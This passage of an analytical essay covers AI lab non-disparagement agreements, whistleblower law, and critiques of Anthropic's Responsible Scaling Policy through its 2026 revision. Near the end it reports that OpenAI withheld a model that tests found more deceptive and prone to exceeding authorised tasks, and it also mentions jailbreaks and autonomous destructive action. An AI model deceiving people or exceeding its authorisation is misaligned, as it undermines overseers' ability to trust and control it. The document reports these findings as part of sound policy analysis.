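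Barnes, one of the people the post expressed concern about, gave a different account of what kept them quiet. Barnes had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had sold all their equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. Barnes said the threat of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. Having signed the agreement probably had some effect, because Barnes wanted a reputation for honouring signed agreements so that labs could trust Barnes with confidential information.

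According to Barnes, three other pressures did more to discourage criticism of AI labs. Confidentiality agreements cover whatever a person learned at a lab. Labs can also become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. This is only one person's account, but if it is typical, a canary reveals less than it seems to, because a former employee can truthfully post one and still be unable to describe the most worrying thing they saw at work.

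### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's releases left some doubts. Several emails said only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreements, and Barnes noted that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. OpenAI also still controlled the sale of its shares. According to CNBC reporting quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) in *OpenAI #8*, in at least two tender offers former employees could sell at most $2 million worth of shares, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Johnson later argued that equity also biases how current staff judge risk.

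On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, published an open letter on the right to warn the public. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The letter asked companies to stop prohibiting criticism about risk and to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish people who revealed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that this last request would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgment, and that colleagues would stop including them in sensitive discussions. Mowshowitz supported the other requests but agreed that this one went too far.

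In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also sought non-disparagement agreements, offering at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He relied on private information and knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had started removing them in June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, and that Anthropic had since released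 him. Habryka's main claim was therefore right, although offering people new money for their silence is less coercive than threatening to take away what they have already earned.

Legislators have since given AI workers some protection. The open letter's signatories had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were legal. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, partly fills this gap. Developers of the most advanced models may not use contracts to stop employees who handle the gravest safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers able to act on it. The law does not protect a critical blog post, the kind of speech OpenAI's agreements prohibited. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report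 serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and would prevent companies from using contracts to remove that protection.

Former employees have also become more outspoken. Fortune (2025) reported that 12 of them had asked the federal judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to consider their criticism of the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken".

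Under the terms that Piper exposed, Robinson's remark could have cost a former employee millions of dollars. Robinson, a senior member of staff, made it on leaving, which suggests that the old threat now deters people much less. But the remark is a general judgment about the company, and confidentiality agreements can still keep people from describing the particular failures behind such a judgment. A few outspoken departures also do not show how many other people left with similar worries and said nothing.

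## Johnson's criticism of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more dangerous. The policy is public, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic follows it. Johnson has criticised it since 2024, mainly because she doubted that Anthropic would keep to it once doing so required significant sacrifices.

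### How the policy worked

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from the testing organisation METR. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) defined such a policy as a statement of how capable a model a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw them as a first step. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. According to the announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the policy covered catastrophes caused by people misusing a model, for example to make bioweapons, or by a model acting destructively on its own.

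By early 2025 the policy relied on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reached one threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using weapons of mass destruction. Each threshold was tied to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered tier of safeguards. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model past the weapons threshold needed ASL-3, with better protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. People generally understood ASL-4 to require protection even against state-backed hackers.

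The levels had force because Anthropic promised to wait if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company had made the policy more flexible in October 2024 but kept this commitment, as its announcement in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows.

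### "OMMC Announces RIP"

*OMMC Announces RIP* (Johnson and Scholl, 2024), published on April Fools' Day, parodied the first version of the policy. In it, the fictional Omnicide Machine Manufacturing Corporation, which builds machines that might kill everyone, announces a "Responsible Increase Policy" with "Omnicidal Ability Levels" in place of safety levels.

The corporation's "firm commitments" are hopes. It hopes not to release "fairly omnicidal" systems before it has "certain safeguards", and it intends not to create any that it is quite sure would kill everyone. After each more lethal update, it will pause for "some amount of time". Through the joke, Johnson argues that nobody can break a rule whose terms are undefined, so the rule restrains nobody. This is partly unfair to Anthropic, which had stated conditions for holding back. However, it had not yet worked out the safeguards for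 its higher levels.

Johnson and Scholl also criticize building a danger in order to study it. The corporation's "Gain of Omnicide" team creates deadly machines to learn how it could have created them safely, and takes advice from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Anthropic had argued that serious safety research needs access to the most capable models. Johnson and Scholl reply that this plan requires stopping just short of disaster, while the developer admits that new abilities appear suddenly and that it doesn't know why. This is a serious objection to training ever more powerful systems for safety research, but a much weaker one to experiments like the auditing game, in which Anthropic planted a harmless flaw in a small model.

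The corporation also worries that if it is too careful, "someone who isn't us" will build the machine first. Another developer might be more reckless, so mocking this fear does not refute it. But every developer can say the same about its rivals, and if they all act on that fear, none of them will slow down.

A METR employee commented that the piece was too serious for April Fools' Day and not very funny, and that they got little from its commentary. The employee acknowledged possible bias, since most people at METR believed in scaling policies, and did not dispute any particular joke. A better criticism would be that the parody doesn't show what a good policy would contain. Johnson was more specific about that the next year.

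### Missing numbers

After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Johnson pointed out in the thread *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* that the company had set numerical limits for the model that were missing from the policy. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, an average score of 80% by people using the model on a test about acquiring bioweapons would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. On a test of bioweapons knowledge, the model would reach the limit if it matched or beat experts on more than 80% of the questions (27 of 33). Johnson approved of these limits and could not see why the policy left its threshold undefined. Anthropic had written in the policy that it was uncertain how to choose one.

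It matters where the number appears, because a company can change a limit in one model's report when it writes the next, without amending its policy. The best defence of leaving the limits out of the policy is that nobody yet knew which numbers to set. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who helped METR develop the idea of such policies and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, gives evidence for this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He recalls that Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

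With an 80% limit in the policy, Anthropic would therefore have known when to act, but not whether the model was dangerous. This fits Johnson's wider view that tests may not show whether a model is safe. Unclear results are also a reason to set the limit in advance, because they give the people who interpret them more freedom.

### Equity and competitors

Johnson discussed that freedom in March 2025, in a long comment on *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*. Anthropic's staff, including those who assess the risks, own a lot of equity in it, and Johnson thought a pause of months or years could destroy the company. People in that position have a strong incentive to read ambiguous evidence as reassuring.

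An employee who holds equity answered a similar charge in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, writing that the equity did not affect their decisions much and was worth keeping for the good the money could do. The employee may be sincere, but people are poor judges of their own bias. Karnofsky's testimony is more useful, especially since he has reasons to defend Anthropic, where he works and where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the abilities that would trigger the next level, because reaching it would have required a very damaging pause. He says he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, and later explained that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives.

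Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 in May 2025 supports him, since the evidence was unclear and Anthropic chose the cautious reading. But Anthropic could meet ASL-3 with a lot of work from many teams, while ASL-4 might have required it to stop.

Johnson's March comment also quoted a clause saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's addition to the total risk would be small. But if five companies each add four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own addition small even though together they create a 20% risk. Johnson worried that staff who judge Anthropic only against its competitors can justify almost anything, so long as they believe they would make better decisions than OpenAI.

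METR had recommended an escape clause of this kind from the start, because if careful developers paused, careless ones could take the lead. METR's version required a company to try other ways of reducing the danger first, then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's clause similarly required it to acknowledge the overall risk and make a case to the US government for regulation. Using the clause would have been embarrassing, which offers some protection, but less than a rule without the exception would.

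### What a commitment means

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it then announced that it would not maintain this commitment. The commitment was useful because it is easier to set an honest limit before anyone owns a valuable model that exceeds it. In May 2025, posting as aysja in a thread by Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, Johnson concluded that if the company could change its commitments whenever it saw fit, people should regard the policy as a "provisional intent to act responsibly" and not as a real promise.

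In response to this kind of criticism, Karnofsky argues that the first version of anything is usually bad, and that holding a company to its early mistakes can make the company less safe. He says teams may spend their time on the wrong protections, or follow the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable and ignore its purpose. He also denies that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, noting that version 3.0 took about a year of effort.

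His account answers the suggestion that Anthropic changes its rules casually, but it does not help anyone who relied on the old ones. It also puts the start of his campaign for the new version in February 2025, so he was already pressing from inside Anthropic to loosen the policy a month later, when Johnson predicted that the company would not pause for long.

### Why Johnson expected no long pause

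In the March comment, Johnson could imagine a long pause only if Anthropic found proof of extreme danger that also convinced its investors and the rest of the world, which would make it politically or legally impossible for competitors to continue too. Johnson thought such proof unlikely. Researchers might learn that a model can do some AI research task, but concluding from this that it may soon improve itself repeatedly takes a lot of inference. Johnson accepted that Anthropic's staff probably care more about the risk than staff at other leading companies, but did not think that caring would do much against such strong incentives.

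Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, writing in the same thread, thought the ability to stop at the right time mattered less than how well Anthropic used its safety researchers. His median guess was that Anthropic would be three months behind the leader when it mattered, with no lead to use for a pause. Yet he also guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause could cut the risk from about 40% to 20%. He counted any equivalent effort as a pause, such as devoting half of a company's computing power and researchers to safety for two years. If he is even roughly right, a company's unwillingness to pause could leave the risk much higher than it would otherwise be.

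### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. Those plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports describe how dangerous Anthropic's models are. The safety levels, which used to organise the policy, have moved to an appendix. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework". Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has the same main sections.

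The most important change is that Anthropic no longer has to stop if safeguards are missing. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the company still promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to "delay" development if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. One reader of the new policy noticed that it requires a Risk Report to weigh benefits against risks but doesn't require the chief executive to follow the result.

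According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change: it would fall behind less responsible developers if it slowed down alone, and the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

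Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing almost as much. The ASL-3 target had been hard but achievable, and it made people work urgently. He credits the old policy with making the models more resistant to jailbreaks. For ASL-4, staff could only try long shots, or make small improvements and hope the requirement came late. He compares this to running five kilometres, where aiming for a personal record produces a faster time than aiming for a world record.

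He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would work as an alarm. There may be a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone that they are dangerous. If Anthropic paused then, he expects it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine a unilateral pause being right in some circumstances, but does not trust himself to specify them in advance.

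Karnofsky makes a good case against an automatic pause, but he also concedes most of what Johnson predicted. He writes that he does not believe any leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this one, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies.

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He cited an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger had firmly defended it. Hubinger answered that he had only been correcting a claim that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. He said that the text stated the conditions and that he had always been open that the approach depended on such policies becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

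Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages and then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. Hubinger was right that the old text contained the conditions, but anyone trying to predict what Anthropic would do also needed to know how likely the text was to change. A confident answer about what the text said would have misled them.

### Johnson's reply to Karnofsky

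Johnson does not appear to have published a longer study of scaling policies under the 2025 grant. Johnson did reply to Karnofsky in a comment on his post, writing that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments entirely. Johnson wrote that many had seen the promise to pause as the policy's main safety benefit, and that some had made career decisions because of it. Johnson considered it a meaningful promise and thought Anthropic broke it by dropping the commitment.

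Johnson also argued that Karnofsky's reasons counted against him. If the threat of a pause tempted staff to understate the risk, that should cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, but Anthropic had responded by removing the threat. Johnson also argued that every company was in a worse position than it had expected if nobody could measure the danger well enough to define red lines. Johnson called Anthropic's decision to abandon the red lines in response "even more reckless" and complained that Karnofsky never mentioned extinction.

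Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He wrote that feeling pressure does not prove a company is badly governed. He agreed that political support for slowing AI had weakened, but thought looser rules would put Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide.

His point about pressure is fair, since most people feel some pressure to avoid bad news, but version 3.0 still relies on the same people's judgment. The natural remedy is review by outsiders with no equity in the company or close ties to it, which Anthropic has adopted in principle. Karnofsky says Anthropic is trying to begin such reviews soon, but the policy requires them only at a very high level of capability.

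Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors, and to delay under the conditions described above, so Johnson went too far in writing that it now promises only to be as safe as the least safe company. Johnson also complained that Anthropic was not pressing for a coordinated pause. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has proposed a way for leading labs to slow down or pause training together and announced plans to discuss it with governments, scientists and competitors. Anthropic maintains that a single lab pausing alone would achieve much less.

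### The prediction and the events of 2026

By early December 2026 Anthropic had announced no long voluntary pause in development, and it had released Claude Fable 5.2 the month before. Johnson's prediction has been correct so far, but this is a weak test. Karnofsky maintained in February that the catastrophic risk from current models was not high, and a company that sincerely believed this would also have continued. Anthropic's decision to rewrite the policy is stronger evidence. The company had expected to reach thresholds before it could provide the required safeguards, and it removed the obligation to stop before reaching them.

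Two other events in 2026 look like counterexamples. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

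OpenAI gave up a planned product because of test results, without waiting for proof that would convince the whole world, which is evidence against the most cynical view of AI companies. But it withheld one model while continuing to develop others, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Johnson's prediction was about a different company and a pause long enough to threaten its survival.

In the other event, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic did not choose this, so it isn't evidence of the company's willingness to pause. The order also took finished models off the market rather than pausing development. Anthropic survived the 19 days, but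 that is too short to test Johnson's claim that a pause of months or years could be fatal.

The order is relevant to Karnofsky's argument about acting alone. A government can impose the same limit on every developer, which removes the fear that a competitor will take the lead. But in June the government acted only against Anthropic, and its competitors could continue.
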